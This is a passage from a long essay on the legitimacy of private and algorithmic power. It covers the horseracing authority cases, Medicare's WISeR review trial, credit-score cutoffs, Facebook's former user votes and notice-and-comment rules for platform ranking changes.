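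The Sixth Circuit's *State of Oklahoma et al. v. United States et al* (2025) upheld the same powers. The FTC can review any penalty from scratch, and it could make a rule requiring the authority to get permission before it acts. The federal government agrees, and its *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the limit on how often a jockey may strike a horse. The authority would watch a video of the race, and the FTC could watch the same video and decide for itself.

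That example is convincing because the video doesn't change between viewings. But reviewing the file later can't undo a search. Penalties also take effect immediately unless the FTC or its judge suspends them, so a vet may lose months of work before winning his appeal. Whatever the Constitution requires, the Fifth Circuit seems right that later review is a poor substitute for control over the first decision.

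In August 2026 the government asked the Supreme Court to settle the disagreement by hearing the Fifth Circuit case. The request was still pending on 8 September, according to the Congressional Research Service. A related dispute concerns who may run such a body. In *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, a December post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Berry (2026) argues that if Congress gives a private body government power, its directors must be appointed the same way as federal officers. The Fifth Circuit rejected that argument because, under the Supreme Court's precedents, the horseracing authority is not part of the government.

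### Medicare's reviewers

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, has delegated the review of some treatments to companies that use AI, in a six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The trial began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery on arthritic knees. A doctor can ask for approval in advance, or provide the treatment first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays.

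Under the trial's published design, the companies must apply Medicare's existing coverage rules, and a licensed clinician, who works for the company, must make any decision to refuse a request. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request with more evidence, or treat the patient anyway and appeal when Medicare declines to pay, though few doctors would want to risk going unpaid for an expensive implant.

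Medicare pays each company a share of the money Medicare saves when the company's reviews prevent unnecessary treatment, and adjusts the payment for the quality of the company's work. With a hypothetical share of 10 percent, a company could earn $2,000 by refusing a $20,000 implant and nothing by approving it.

The Supreme Court has accepted private decision-makers in Medicare before. In *Schweiker v. McClure* (1982), insurance companies had chosen the officers who heard disputes over certain claims. The Court saw no reason to suspect bias, partly because federal funds covered both the claims and the officers' salaries, so the insurers saved none of their own money by denying claims. WISeR's companies make only the first decision, and patients keep their right to appeal, so *Schweiker* doesn't settle whether the payment scheme is lawful. But the justices in *Carter Coal* distrusted private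 rulemakers for having interests of their own, and in WISeR the government created such an interest through the payment scheme.

Defenders of WISeR can reply that doctors also have a financial interest, since they earn money by treating people, and that Medicare pays for a lot of useless treatment. This is a good argument for having a reviewer, but a weak argument for tying the reviewer's pay to the savings. A flat fee per review would remove the reviewer's financial interest in denials. Taking back the reviewer's payment after a successful appeal would reduce that interest, and Medicare already does this with auditors who earn a share of the overpayments they find.

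### A private score in a public rule

A government can also write a company's score into its rules without asking the company to decide anything. The Federal Housing Administration insures mortgages for people who might otherwise struggle to get one. Its long-standing rules let borrowers with a credit score of at least 580 put down as little as 3.5 percent of the price. Borrowers with scores from 500 to 579 must put down at least 10 percent, and those below 500 don't qualify. On a $300,000 house, scoring 579 instead of 580 raises the minimum down payment from $10,500 to $30,000.

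Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, decided how many points a borrower loses for a missed payment, and under the FHA's score cutoff, one point could cost a homebuyer $19,500. By the reasoning in *Consumers' Research*, this is probably not an improper delegation, because the agency chose the cutoff and can change it or stop using the score. But Fair Isaac publishes only the rough importance of each factor, such as 35 percent for payment history, so borrowers can't check the formula that a public rule depends on.

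An agency keeps more control if it specifies which version of a score to use. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders and have been under government control since 2008, relied for years on FICO versions about two decades old. Those versions ignored newer kinds of evidence, but FICO's maker, Fair Isaac, could not change the rules for homebuyers by updating its product. Under a 2018 law, their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, sets the standards for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to approve a new score.

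In July 2025 the agency's director, Bill Pulte, announced on X that lenders could also use VantageScore 4.0, which belongs to the three large credit bureaus. Competition between scores may make them cheaper or more accurate. But a borrower with 610 on one score and 640 on the other depends on which one the lender picks. In November 2025 Fannie Mae dropped its minimum score of 620 for loans that its own software assesses, so a borrower with Ms Ortiz's score of 610 no longer fails for that reason alone. The software can still turn her down after weighing her whole application. This assessment may be fairer to her than a published cutoff, but it is harder to predict.

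### Power that nobody granted

The private nondelegation doctrine limits how much power the government may give to private parties, so it doesn't apply where the government gave none. Congress didn't ask Meta to rank posts, ride-hailing companies to remove drivers with low ratings, or the bookshop to recommend novels. As a result, the horseracing authority needs a federal agency's approval for a rule about horseshoes, while Meta can change what more than 2 billion people see without such approval.

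The rest of the Constitution doesn't fill this gap, because most of it binds only "state actors", meaning the government and those who act for it. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), New York City had chosen a private non-profit to run the public-access channels on Manhattan's cable system. The non-profit suspended two producers after they made a film criticising it. They sued under the First Amendment and lost by five votes to four. The majority said a private body can become a state actor if it does something that only governments have traditionally done, such as running elections, or if the government compels its action or acts jointly with it. It held that hosting other people's speech is not a traditional government function. The dissenters thought the city had hired the non-profit to run a public forum.

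If a body that the city had chosen was not a state actor, a social network that no government chose is very unlikely to be one. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2020 that YouTube is not a state actor. It rejected a comparison with a company town, whose owner the Supreme Court required in 1946 to respect free speech. The First Amendment is limited to state actors for good reason, since it might otherwise stop Facebook from removing racist abuse and make the bookshop recommend books its owner finds hateful. But this limit determines only which duties the Constitution itself imposes on a company, not which duties a legislature could add.

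German courts impose some procedural duties on powerful private bodies without treating them as the state. In 2018 the Federal Constitutional Court heard the complaint of a football fan who had received a nationwide stadium ban. It held that if a private organiser opens an event to the public, and exclusion would keep people out of an important part of social life, the organiser needs a factual reason to exclude someone. It must also normally hear that person first. (The fan still lost, because the judges accepted that there had been enough reason to ban him.)

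The Federal Court of Justice applied similar principles to Facebook in 2021. It accepted that Facebook may ban posts that the criminal law allows, but held that it must tell users when it removes a post and warn them before it suspends an account. In both cases, Facebook must give its reasons, let the user reply and then decide again. Because Facebook's terms did not sufficiently guarantee these steps, the court held the relevant terms invalid and ordered the company to restore the posts. The court reviewed the standard terms for fairness, taking account of the users' freedom of expression and the company's own freedoms. Slawson had proposed a similar review of American form contracts fifty years earlier.

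These rulings protect people when a platform acts against a particular post or account. If a publisher loses most of its readers because Meta changed a weight in its ranking formula, Meta doesn't owe the publisher a hearing, because it hasn't removed anything. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons for demotions as well, but only when they demote an item for being illegal or breaking their terms.

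### Does property law delegate power?

Robert Hale, an American lawyer and economist, would have said that Meta's power comes partly from the state. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), he argued that property law gives owners power over everyone else. A man with no land or money needs food, but the food around him belongs to other people, and the police will stop him from taking it. He therefore has to work for somebody who can pay him, largely on that person's terms. No law orders him to take the job, but the law enforces the ownership that leaves him no alternative. Hale did not think such coercion was always bad, and he recognised that workers also coerce employers by withholding their labour. He wanted people to see that the state had distributed this power and could distribute it differently.

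Meta controls its servers because the law punishes people who break into them, and a landlord can reject an applicant because the police will remove anyone who moves in without permission. Lawmakers decided what ownership includes, which weakens the argument that companies may do as they like with what they own.

But Hale's argument doesn't show that every owner needs the kind of authority that a government needs. Trespass law also backs the bookshop owner, and anyone who refuses to invite a neighbour to dinner. American courts faced this difficulty after *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), in which white homeowners had sued to enforce an agreement not to sell houses to Black buyers. The Supreme Court held that a court's enforcement of the agreement was state action. If that reasoning applied everywhere, almost any private choice that ended in a lawsuit would become an act of the state, and later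 courts have mostly refused to extend it.

Hale's account also explains the lender's power better than it explains Meta's. The lender can refuse Ms Ortiz because the law protects its money. Trespass law stops a publisher from rearranging Facebook's feed, but the publisher depends on Facebook mainly because the publisher's readers are there.

Even if property is a delegation of power, it comes with unusually little direction or oversight. The town council told its lift inspectors what to check and could overrule them. Property law doesn't specify what Meta's ranking should achieve, and no official reviews the weights. Hale's argument gives critics a reason to hold the state responsible for corporate power, but it doesn't show that companies have the authority that comes from a limited and supervised task.

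### Can a company act in the people's name?

Chiara Cordelli, a political philosopher at the University of Chicago, argues that even careful delegation has limits. Her book *The Privatized State* (2020) builds on Immanuel Kant's idea that people are free only if they are not subject to another private person's will. A state can rule people without violating that freedom if its officials decide in the name of everyone, including the people affected. But rules leave gaps, and whoever fills them when applying a rule makes part of that rule. Cordelli argues that when a private contractor does this, the decision remains the contractor's own, even if the government authorised the contractor and the decision is good. If a government hands over too many such decisions, she argues, its citizens are again subject to private wills.

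WISeR is a good test of this argument. US law lets Medicare pay only for treatment that is "reasonable and necessary", and under WISeR a clinician at a private company may have to decide whether a patient with a bad knee has tried enough physiotherapy before surgery. On Cordelli's view, something would still be wrong with this arrangement even if the company received a flat fee and made no more mistakes than Medicare's own staff.

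An official at Medicare would also have to use her own judgment, but Cordelli replies that officials belong to a public institution whose rules, training and chain of command direct them towards shared purposes, whereas a company also has to satisfy its owners. This is truer of a good civil service than a bad one. The Arkansas officials who let an algorithm cut Louella Jones's home care, for example, were public employees. Cordelli could say that they failed to act in the public's name, but then public employment is not enough for that, even if it is necessary.

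Her argument applies less to the FHA's use of credit scores. Fair Isaac set its formula without deciding who deserved public insurance, and an agency that studied the formula and tested its effects could adopt it as its own rule. The company would then have nothing left to decide when a particular borrower applied. But if the agency accepted every new version without reviewing it, the company would again be making part of the public rule.

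Meta doesn't claim to rank posts in the public's name, so Cordelli's argument doesn't directly count against its feed. But the argument is a reason to doubt that Congress could make the feed legitimate just by passing a one-sentence law authorising Meta to rank posts as it saw fit. A publisher that objected to the ranking the day before the law passed would have no reason to stop objecting, because Meta would still be choosing the same weights for the same purposes.

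## Legitimacy and who must have a say

A tenant-screening company may have no right to decide who gets a flat, even if it makes few mistakes and most tenants think its score is fair. Its accuracy means that it performs well. The tenants' approval gives it perceived legitimacy, the belief among people subject to a power that its holder exercises it rightfully. Legitimacy is the moral right to exercise that power. A company can perform well, be seen as legitimate or be legitimate without the other two, so neither an accuracy test nor an opinion poll can show that it has the right.

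### What, how and who

Lazar asks what people use a power for, how they use it, and who is entitled to use it. A ride-hailing company could do well on the "what" question by removing only dangerous drivers, and on the "how" question by publishing its rules, applying them consistently and hearing appeals. The "who" question is what entitles this company, rather than a court or the drivers themselves, to decide who may drive. Lazar calls the right to govern "authority" and uses "legitimacy" for the "how" question. Here, "legitimacy" means the right to govern, as it does for most philosophers.

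A company that governs a thousand drivers threatens the three values on which Lazar bases his argument: liberty, relational equality and collective self-determination. Each value underlies one of the three complaints he finds mixed together in the idea of domination. By liberty, he means a low risk of wrongful interference. People have relational equality if they live together as moral equals under institutions that reflect this, and collective self-determination if they jointly shape the terms of their shared life.

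Using the power well makes wrongful removals less likely. Fair procedures make them less likely still, and they restore some equality because drivers can hold the company to its own rules. But the company still wrote those rules. Lazar concludes that the right to govern must come from the people governed, through democratic procedures. In an emergency, a good enough purpose can excuse power that lacks this backing, but not if the company could get the backing without undue burden.

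Authorising a company in this way is different from consenting to each of its rules, since a driver who votes against a rule hasn't agreed to it. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) defends democratic authorisation because it gives her as much influence over the decision as anyone else has. This answers the complaint about equality well, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about self-determination, because one vote in a thousand gives her little control, and a driver who loses every vote may feel no more self-governing than before.

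Meta's Oversight Board has good procedures but lacks authorisation. The company, then called Facebook, set up the Board to review its decisions about which posts to remove, and the Board began hearing cases in 2020. Its members come from outside the company, users can appeal to it, and it publishes its reasons. The Board's charter requires Meta to follow its rulings on individual posts unless that would break the law, but lets Meta reject its advice on policy. Lazar finds the Board's decisions often reasonable and its procedure often impeccable. But the Board's power comes from Facebook's decision to create it, and the people it governs had no part in that decision. Abiri likewise thinks such a body can help justify how a platform moderates posts, but not the platform having so much power over public debate.

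Kings founded some of the courts that later restrained kings, but elected legislatures eventually took over responsibility for those courts. No electorate has done that for the Oversight Board, so pointing to respectable institutions with worse origins is a weak defence of it. A partial comparison is the independent bodies that hear users' disputes with platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, which national regulators certify. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, started with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust. Voters can trace its role back to lawmakers they elected, but platforms don't have to obey its decisions. The Board can bind Meta but has no public authorisation, and neither body can order Meta to change a ranking weight.

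### Why people accept or reject a ruler

Abiri writes about perceived legitimacy, which matters because people cooperate more readily with a power they think is rightful. Performing well doesn't guarantee that people will see a power as rightful. Social media gave far more people the means to speak and organise, but many of them still asked why a handful of companies should set the rules.

Abiri distinguishes two ways in which law can make power more acceptable. Thin legality consists of law's outward forms, such as published, stable rules that trained officials apply consistently. Thick legality also requires that a political community write the rules, hear the reasons for them and be able to challenge them.

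Thin legality, meaning legal form without independent courts or guaranteed rights, can by itself make policies seem more legitimate. Abiri cites a 2021 study by Fu, Xu and Zhang that found this effect among people in China, even for online censorship. Signs of fair treatment, such as a chance to be heard, had a larger effect. Some respondents may have been wary of criticising their government, but that alone would not explain why legal form made a difference.

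An unjust ruler can gain acceptance by being orderly. Stone and Mittelstadt give reasons to expect that people will also accept unjust automated systems. People stop questioning what they use every day, numbers look objective, and companies often keep secret how their systems work. Volkswagen and Enron both had good reputations until their misconduct became public.

People can also reject a ruler who governs well. An elected parliament might set up a public credit register with fair rules and independent appeals. If the register's letters are unreadable and few people know they can appeal, those it scores poorly may well think it arbitrary. They would be wrong about its right to score them, but the register would have given them little chance to know better.

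Abiri proposes three principles for avoiding this. Integration means placing important rules in institutions that people already accept as rulemakers, such as legislatures and regulators. One version is a publicly written constitution for an AI model. Familiarity means presenting rules and reasons in forms people know how to use, such as a plain-language rulebook with a log of changes. Contestation means giving people an impartial review, by a known deadline, that can lead to a remedy.

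For a tenant score, a regulator might decide which records can count (integration), the screening company might announce each change in advance (familiarity), and a reviewer might correct the rule as well as the result (contestation). Integration and contestation would make the company's power more legitimate as well as more acceptable, because they take some of it away. Familiarity is easier to abuse, since a company can clearly explain an unjust rule. Abiri warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which companies consult and publish without changing anything.

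### Can good results be enough?

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that an authority could be legitimate even if nobody had authorised it. According to the "service conception" he set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), people should treat an authority's directives as binding if doing so helps them act on the reasons they already have better than deciding for themselves would. Nobody elects a doctor, for example, but a diabetic who wants to stay healthy will probably do better by following her doctor's instructions than by working out her own treatment.

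Stone and Mittelstadt object that being good at a decision doesn't entitle anyone to make it. A careful investor might manage a reckless friend's money much better, but he may not simply take over. Raz can answer cases like this because he later added that authority extends only to matters where getting the right result is more important than deciding for oneself, and people have some reason to run their own finances even if they run them badly.

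A credit score that predicts default better than loan officers do is a harder case. In the earlier example, lenders refused 15 percent of good borrowers when they used their own judgment and 5 percent when they used the more accurate shared score. A loan officer wants to lend to people who will repay, and she will do so more often if she follows the score, so on Raz's account she has good reason to treat it as binding.

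It doesn't follow that the score has authority over Ms Ortiz, whom it would stop from borrowing. The score serves the lender's aim of avoiding losses, but her aims are different. She might reasonably accept a 15 percent risk of default to pay for training that would double her income, and the score doesn't measure what the loan would do for her. Even an accurate score can therefore pass Raz's test for the lender and fail it for the borrower.

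A defender could answer that borrowers also gain from accurate scores, because lenders who lose less money can charge lower interest. Ms Ortiz may therefore have reason to support such a system even though lenders sometimes refuse her because of it. This is a plausible argument for having credit scores, but it doesn't justify a cutoff of 620 over one of 600, or this formula over an equally accurate one under which she would have qualified. Someone has to make those choices, and the accuracy of the scores doesn't determine who that should be.

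Lenders may not need new authorisation, because existing law may already entitle them to set the terms of a loan. Stone and Mittelstadt accept this, but they are concerned with the new power that automation creates, as when an outside company's formula takes over part of a policy. A lender's right to choose its own borrowers therefore defends its cutoff score better than it defends a scoring company's decision to count an old medical debt against people at every lender in the country.

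John Rawls offered an alternative to basing legitimacy on results or majority votes. He held that political power is legitimate if its holders follow a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could accept, despite their different religions and philosophies. Some philosophers would extend this idea to algorithms by asking companies to justify them with reasons everyone could accept. Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that such reasons could settle detailed questions. Shared principles might rule out a credit score that counts a borrower's religion, but reasonable people will still disagree about how many good borrowers a lender may refuse to avoid one default.

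### Reasons the public can check

People cannot sensibly authorise a power, or hold anyone to account for it, if they cannot find out how its holder uses it. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) concludes that those who govern must be able to explain their decisions well enough for a reasonably competent citizen to work out whether they are governing rightfully.

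In Lazar's example, a town's residents decide to appoint 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies only them and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up some litter. You cannot tell whether he is a constable or an impostor, so Lazar thinks the town has failed to give the constable authority over you, even though the computer picked him.

The EU's legal right to an explanation belongs to the person scored, but Lazar's duty to explain is owed mainly to the whole political community. A company could therefore owe it even if no applicant complained. The company doesn't have to explain every decision, as long as it could explain any of them if asked. In a feed, the rank of one post usually matters little but the overall pattern matters a lot, so an explanation of the whole system is more useful.

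A model with billions of internal settings might seem impossible to explain to the public. Lazar replies that citizens don't need to know how each setting works. They need to know enough to judge whether the company is using its power properly. A tenant-screening company could tell them a good deal:

| What citizens need to judge | What the company could show them |
|---|---|
| Which rule it applies | What the score predicts, such as a missed rent payment within a year |
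| Whether the evidence is suitable | Which records the model learned from and which it uses |
| Whether it treats like cases alike | Whether the score changes if only an irrelevant fact, such as race, changes |
| Whether the result is reliable | How often a small change in the data, or another equally accurate model, would reverse it |
| Who is responsible | Who chose the objective and the threshold, and who gave them the right to |

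Testing for racial bias is harder than the table suggests. A model can infer race from other facts, such as an address, so changing one entry in an applicant's file may leave the score the same even if the model disadvantages Black applicants.

Knowing the rule a system follows can be enough to expose a bad system, without looking inside a neural network. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme sent debt notices to people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. It calculated the debts by spreading a person's annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she was out of work and properly claiming benefits. The law did not allow the government to calculate debts this way.

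Some people think accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would choose a drug that works for unknown reasons over a worse one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that trials can show whether a drug works, and patients can usually trust that their doctor wants them to recover. Credit scores meet these conditions only in part. A lender can check its predictions for people it accepts but not for those it refuses, and its interests only partly match applicants' interests.

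Secrecy can also have a good purpose, since businesses that knew exactly how a search engine ranked them could game the results. That may justify keeping some weights from the public, but it is a poor reason to hide the objective, or to hide the weights from an independent auditor.

### Who is the public?

Democratic authorisation requires someone to decide who can vote. A vote can't settle this, because someone would first have to decide who could take part in it.

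Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The idea is attractive, but it includes too many people. Robert Nozick gave a counterexample in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If four men propose to a woman, her answer will greatly affect all of them, but none of them is entitled to vote on it.

Under the all-subjected principle, only people bound by a decision should have a say in it. A woman's suitors therefore get no say in whom she marries, because she doesn't govern them. But many philosophers take "subjected" to mean that a state can force people to comply. On that reading, rental applicants would get no say over a score that keeps them out of every flat in town, because nobody forces them to do anything. The principle works better for companies if people count as subjected when they cannot practically avoid the outcome.

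| Person | Affected? | Subjected? |
|---|---|---|
| Reader who could easily leave the feed | Yes | Barely |
| Small publisher with no other route to readers | Yes | Yes |
| Voter with no account, whose country's campaign the feed has changed | Yes | No |
| Rental applicant where most landlords use the same score | Yes | Yes |
| Landlord who buys the score | Yes | No, because he can ignore it |
| Neighbour of whoever gets the flat | Yes | No |

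Applying the all-affected principle to Facebook would mean consulting its more than 2 billion users and many other people. Even if only users voted, a country with 20 million of them would have about 1 percent of the votes, so people elsewhere would decide what its citizens saw before an election. Separate votes in each country would avoid this, and Meta could use different ranking weights in different places. But posts cross borders, so publishers would still depend on weights that foreigners had chosen.

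The all-subjected principle gives a smaller group, but that group also varies by country. *Digital Platforms and Epistemic Authority*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, contrasts Myanmar, where Facebook's users had few other sources of information, with Brazil, which blocked X until X's owner, Elon Musk, gave way to the supreme court. The same formula can therefore bind people much more tightly in one country than in another. The people it binds most may also find it hardest to be heard. Meta ignored warnings from civil society groups in Myanmar about Facebook's role in the genocide there until the groups had won the support of the United Nations and the international press.

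Under the all-subjected principle, applicants should have a say in how tenants are scored, including those who get a flat because someone else was rejected over their score. Applicants are hard to assemble because most of this month's will have homes by next year, when other people will be looking. A legislature or a tenants' organisation would have to speak for future applicants.

Giving applicants sole control would also be a mistake. They might ban the use of eviction records, and landlords who feared unpaid rent might then demand larger deposits, which would hurt the poorest applicants. Whoever makes the rule should therefore hear from landlords, even though landlords are not subject to the score. The all-affected principle seems right about whose interests a rulemaker must consider, and the all-subjected principle about who should share in the decision.

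### The case against democratising AI

In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes giving more people a direct part in more decisions about AI. He argues that this would duplicate the work of existing institutions, use resources in ways that lead to injustice, and create its own moral blind spots. He also argues that it would be the wrong response to the injustices that prompt people to ask for it.

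If 2 billion Facebook users each spent ten minutes considering one proposed change, they would spend about 333 million hours on it, or more than 160,000 years of full-time work. A platform may change its weights several times a year. In practice, few people would take part, and those with the most free time would have the most influence. A driver who works 60 hours a week might have less say over the rating cutoff than a retired passenger.

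Himmelreich also doubts that AI needs this kind of legitimation. According to *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024), he thinks coercion, pervasive effects and shared systems of cooperation can make participation worth the burden, but denies that AI adds any of these. For example, a court could already send people to jail before it used a risk score.

Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI coerces people in a broader sense, because nobody can live normally in a modern society without being subject to it. This argument is persuasive when applied to a tenant score that most landlords use, but much less so when applied to a feed that readers can leave, and it fails for the bookshop's customers.

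Stone and Mittelstadt have a better reply, which is that a new relation of power needs legitimation whether or not anyone is coerced more than before. When a court adopts a private company's risk score, the company gains influence it never had over who goes to jail. Shared scores can also have pervasive effects that separate decisions lack, as when ten lenders using the same score all refuse the same good borrowers.

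The two sides agree more than Himmelreich's title suggests. He wants to make the agencies that carry out collective decisions more democratic, and Maas and Moreno Inglés would involve representative groups instead of everybody. Stone and Mittelstadt would have legislatures and regulators set limits and leave technical choices to experts, much as the law governs insurers without setting each premium. They add that unequal societies never give everyone equal influence, but that a flawed democratic process can still confer some legitimacy. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* also favours indirect democratic oversight, because direct participation could be costly and burden citizens.

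The remaining disagreement is whether existing institutions are enough. They could be enough for tenant scores, since a legislature can decide which records count and require a proper appeal. The same is true of drivers' ratings, although Colorado's new act probably leaves drivers out. Himmelreich's answer works less well for feeds. In the United States, the First Amendment prevents legislatures from dictating the weights of a feed that expresses its owner's editorial judgment. Under an authoritarian government, state control of the weights could be worse than Meta's. People in both places might get a say only through a procedure that the company agreed to, and Himmelreich's worries about cost and unequal influence would apply to that procedure too.

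## Notice and comment for model changes

A company that will not let the public vote on its ranking weights could still announce a change in advance and answer people's objections. American agencies have had to do this for most new rules since 1946, under a procedure called notice and comment. It is less demanding than a vote, because only people with something to say need take part and the rulemaker keeps the final decision.

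### How agencies do it

The procedure has six main steps.

1. The agency publishes the proposed rule, or a description of the issues, in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and names the law that lets it act. People can then object while the agency can still easily change its mind.
2. It explains its reasons and releases the main studies and data behind them, which courts have insisted on since the 1970s. A steelmaker can't find the mistake in a pollution model it has never seen.
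3. Anyone may send written comments, usually for 30 to 60 days. Commenters often know things the agency doesn't, such as what a new filter costs to run.
4. The agency considers the comments and answers the significant ones. It need not agree with them or reply to every letter, but it must show that it has thought about serious objections.
5. It publishes the final rule, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect, so that people have time to adjust. If the final rule differs from the proposal in a way nobody could have expected, the agency has to ask for comments again.
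6. Anyone the rule harms can go to court. The judges don't choose a better rule. They check whether the agency had the power to make this one, followed the steps and gave adequate reasons.

If courts couldn't review rules, an agency could safely neglect to answer public comments. In 2024 the Supreme Court suspended an EPA plan to reduce smog that drifts across state borders, because the agency had probably failed to answer an objection about what would happen if some states dropped out.

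An agency may adopt a rule that 90 percent of commenters oppose, because comments are not votes, but it may have to abandon a popular rule if a single commenter finds a fatal error. It can skip notice and comment for statements of policy, which is what the EPA called its waste model, and for "good cause", such as an emergency.

Comments help an agency use its power well, but the agency gets that power from Congress. A company that copied the procedure would have no such source of authority, so notice and comment would help with Lazar's "how" question but do little to answer his "who" question.

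### Van Loo's rules for platforms

*Federal Rules of Platform Procedure* (Van Loo, 2020) sets out a detailed plan for imposing public procedures on platforms. Van Loo, a law professor at Boston University, treats platforms as private courthouses because they settle disputes. Amazon, for example, decides whether a seller's goods are counterfeit, and Google decides whether to demote a page that someone calls defamatory. Federal law already regulates how credit card companies and credit bureaus handle disputes, but it leaves platforms almost free to handle them as they like.

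Van Loo decides how much procedure a platform owes by using a test that the Supreme Court applies to the government. The test weighs what the person could lose, how much extra safeguards would reduce the risk of a mistake, and how burdensome those safeguards would be. A driver who lives on the income from one app could lose a great deal, but the author of a post that slips from tenth place to twelfth loses very little, so a hearing for every such post would be excessive.

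Van Loo would require platforms to meet deadlines, give reasons, let people see the case against them and provide a human decision-maker for important cases. Except in urgent cases, platforms would have to investigate before suspending an account. People could then appeal to an outside body with salaried judges, whom the platforms would pay but not choose. Users could also sue over procedural failures, with damages that rise with the platform's size. Van Loo argues that small penalties are one reason credit reports have stayed full of errors despite the rules on disputes.

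Nearly all of this concerns disputes over particular decisions. A driver whose average has fallen below 4.6 could try to show that a passenger lied, but would find it harder to argue that 4.6 is the wrong cutoff. The appeals body offers a partial way to challenge the cutoff, since it could overturn a platform's precedents as well as its decisions, but only after somebody had lost work. Van Loo wants to take at least one of the executive, legislative and judicial powers away from platforms, and his plan mostly removes the judicial power. Facebook once tried notice and comment, which applies to the legislative power.

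### Facebook's votes

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms, seemingly allowing it to use people's information indefinitely after they had left. Users protested, and the company backed down. On 26 February, Facebook (2009) promised to publish future changes to its governing documents, take comments, and summarise the main comments with its replies. Users would vote on any proposal that attracted enough interest, and the result would bind the company if more than 30 percent of active users took part.

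Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, in *A Democracy called Facebook?*, describe how the system worked until it ended in 2012. A proposal went to a vote if it drew 7,000 comments, and only two of the eleven proposals subject to that rule did so. The first vote, on the system's founding documents, did not depend on the number of comments. (Engelmann and colleagues write that it had no comment phase at all, but the ballot, as openDemocracy quoted it, referred to a 30-day comment period.)

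| Vote | People who voted | Needed for a binding result | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | More than 600,000 | About 60 million | 74% for the new documents | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | About 270 million | 87% for keeping the old policies | Adopted the new ones |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | About 318 million | 88% for keeping the old policies, including the right to vote | Adopted the new ones and ended the votes |

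The 30 percent quorum made a binding vote practically impossible. Fewer than one user in a thousand voted in December 2012, and a third of a billion people were unlikely to read a privacy policy in a week. eWeek's *Facebook to End User Voting on Privacy Policies* pointed out that as Facebook grew, the 7,000 comments became easier to collect while the quorum became harder to reach. The quorum rose from about 60 million people to about 318 million. After the first vote, Facebook said it would consider lowering the quorum (Associated Press, 2009), but it was still 30 percent when voting ended.

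Facebook had an argument for ignoring the results. If the December vote had bound the company, 589,141 people would have decided for more than a billion, and nothing suggests they were typical. A random sample of a few thousand users would have been a better guide to what users wanted.

Facebook gave a different reason for ending the votes. In *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*, Schrage (2012), its head of communications and public policy, wrote that the 7,000-comment trigger had rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality. This was partly true, since the privacy activist Max Schrems had set up a website to help users reach the threshold, and many of them pasted in the same text. But Facebook had written the rule that counted comments, and people who wanted a vote had no other way to get one. Earlier that year, in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote*, Schrage (2012) had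 also argued that Facebook had less need for its own system of accountability because it now answered to regulators in the United States and Ireland.

Many users seem not to have known about the last vote. Engelmann and colleagues analysed 5,269 comments from around that time and found people complaining that Facebook's message had gone to spam or that they had read it too late. Schrage (2012), in *Our Site Governance Vote*, answered the general charge of poor notice by citing emails, notices in people's feeds and wide press coverage. People who comment on a governance page aren't a random sample, so their complaints don't show how many others missed the notice. Still, Facebook allowed only seven days, including Thanksgiving, for comments on the proposal to abolish voting. It had also learned from a 2010 experiment on 61 million users that messages on its site could get people to vote in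 congressional elections, but Engelmann and colleagues note that it made no such effort for its own vote.

Whether the comments changed anything is harder to judge. By June 2012 Facebook had processed more than 150,000 comments and, according to Schrage, had made dozens of substantive changes in response. In December it clarified how it would share information with its affiliates. Engelmann and colleagues thought the comments had little or no influence on Facebook's decisions. Both accounts could be right if users improved the wording of policies that Facebook had already decided to adopt. Users also had to accept or reject each document whole, so someone who liked the new message filters but wanted to keep the vote could not say so on the ballot.

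Facebook's comment and voting system never covered ranking, because Facebook exempted product decisions from the start. Even if the votes had survived until 2018, Facebook could have introduced its points system for comments and likes without consulting users.

### What the law already requires

Several laws now make companies carry out parts of the agencies' procedure. Australia's 2021 news bargaining code requires a platform to give news businesses at least 14 days' notice of a planned algorithm change that is likely to have a significant effect on the traffic it sends to news. If the change relates to a matter of urgent public interest, the platform can instead give notice up to 48 hours afterward. But the code binds only platforms that the Treasurer designates, and no Treasurer designated one in the code's first four years. In December 2024 the government proposed a charge on large platforms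 that do not pay publishers, but that plan does not cover notice.

The EU's platform-to-business regulation, which has applied since July 2020, protects businesses that reach consumers through a platform. The platform must announce changes to its terms at least 15 days ahead, and the terms must list the main parameters that determine ranking and explain their relative importance. Adding a new main parameter would therefore require notice, but changing the weight of an existing one might not. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing most of the regulation because newer laws overlap with much of it. The European Parliament and the member states must agree before the repeal can take effect.

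The Digital Services Act, one of those newer laws, requires less warning. Article 14 requires services to tell users about significant changes to their terms but sets no notice period. Article 27 requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommenders, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have to change them, such as a feed without profiling. A platform whose terms already list comments as its most important signal could probably double their weight without changing those terms.

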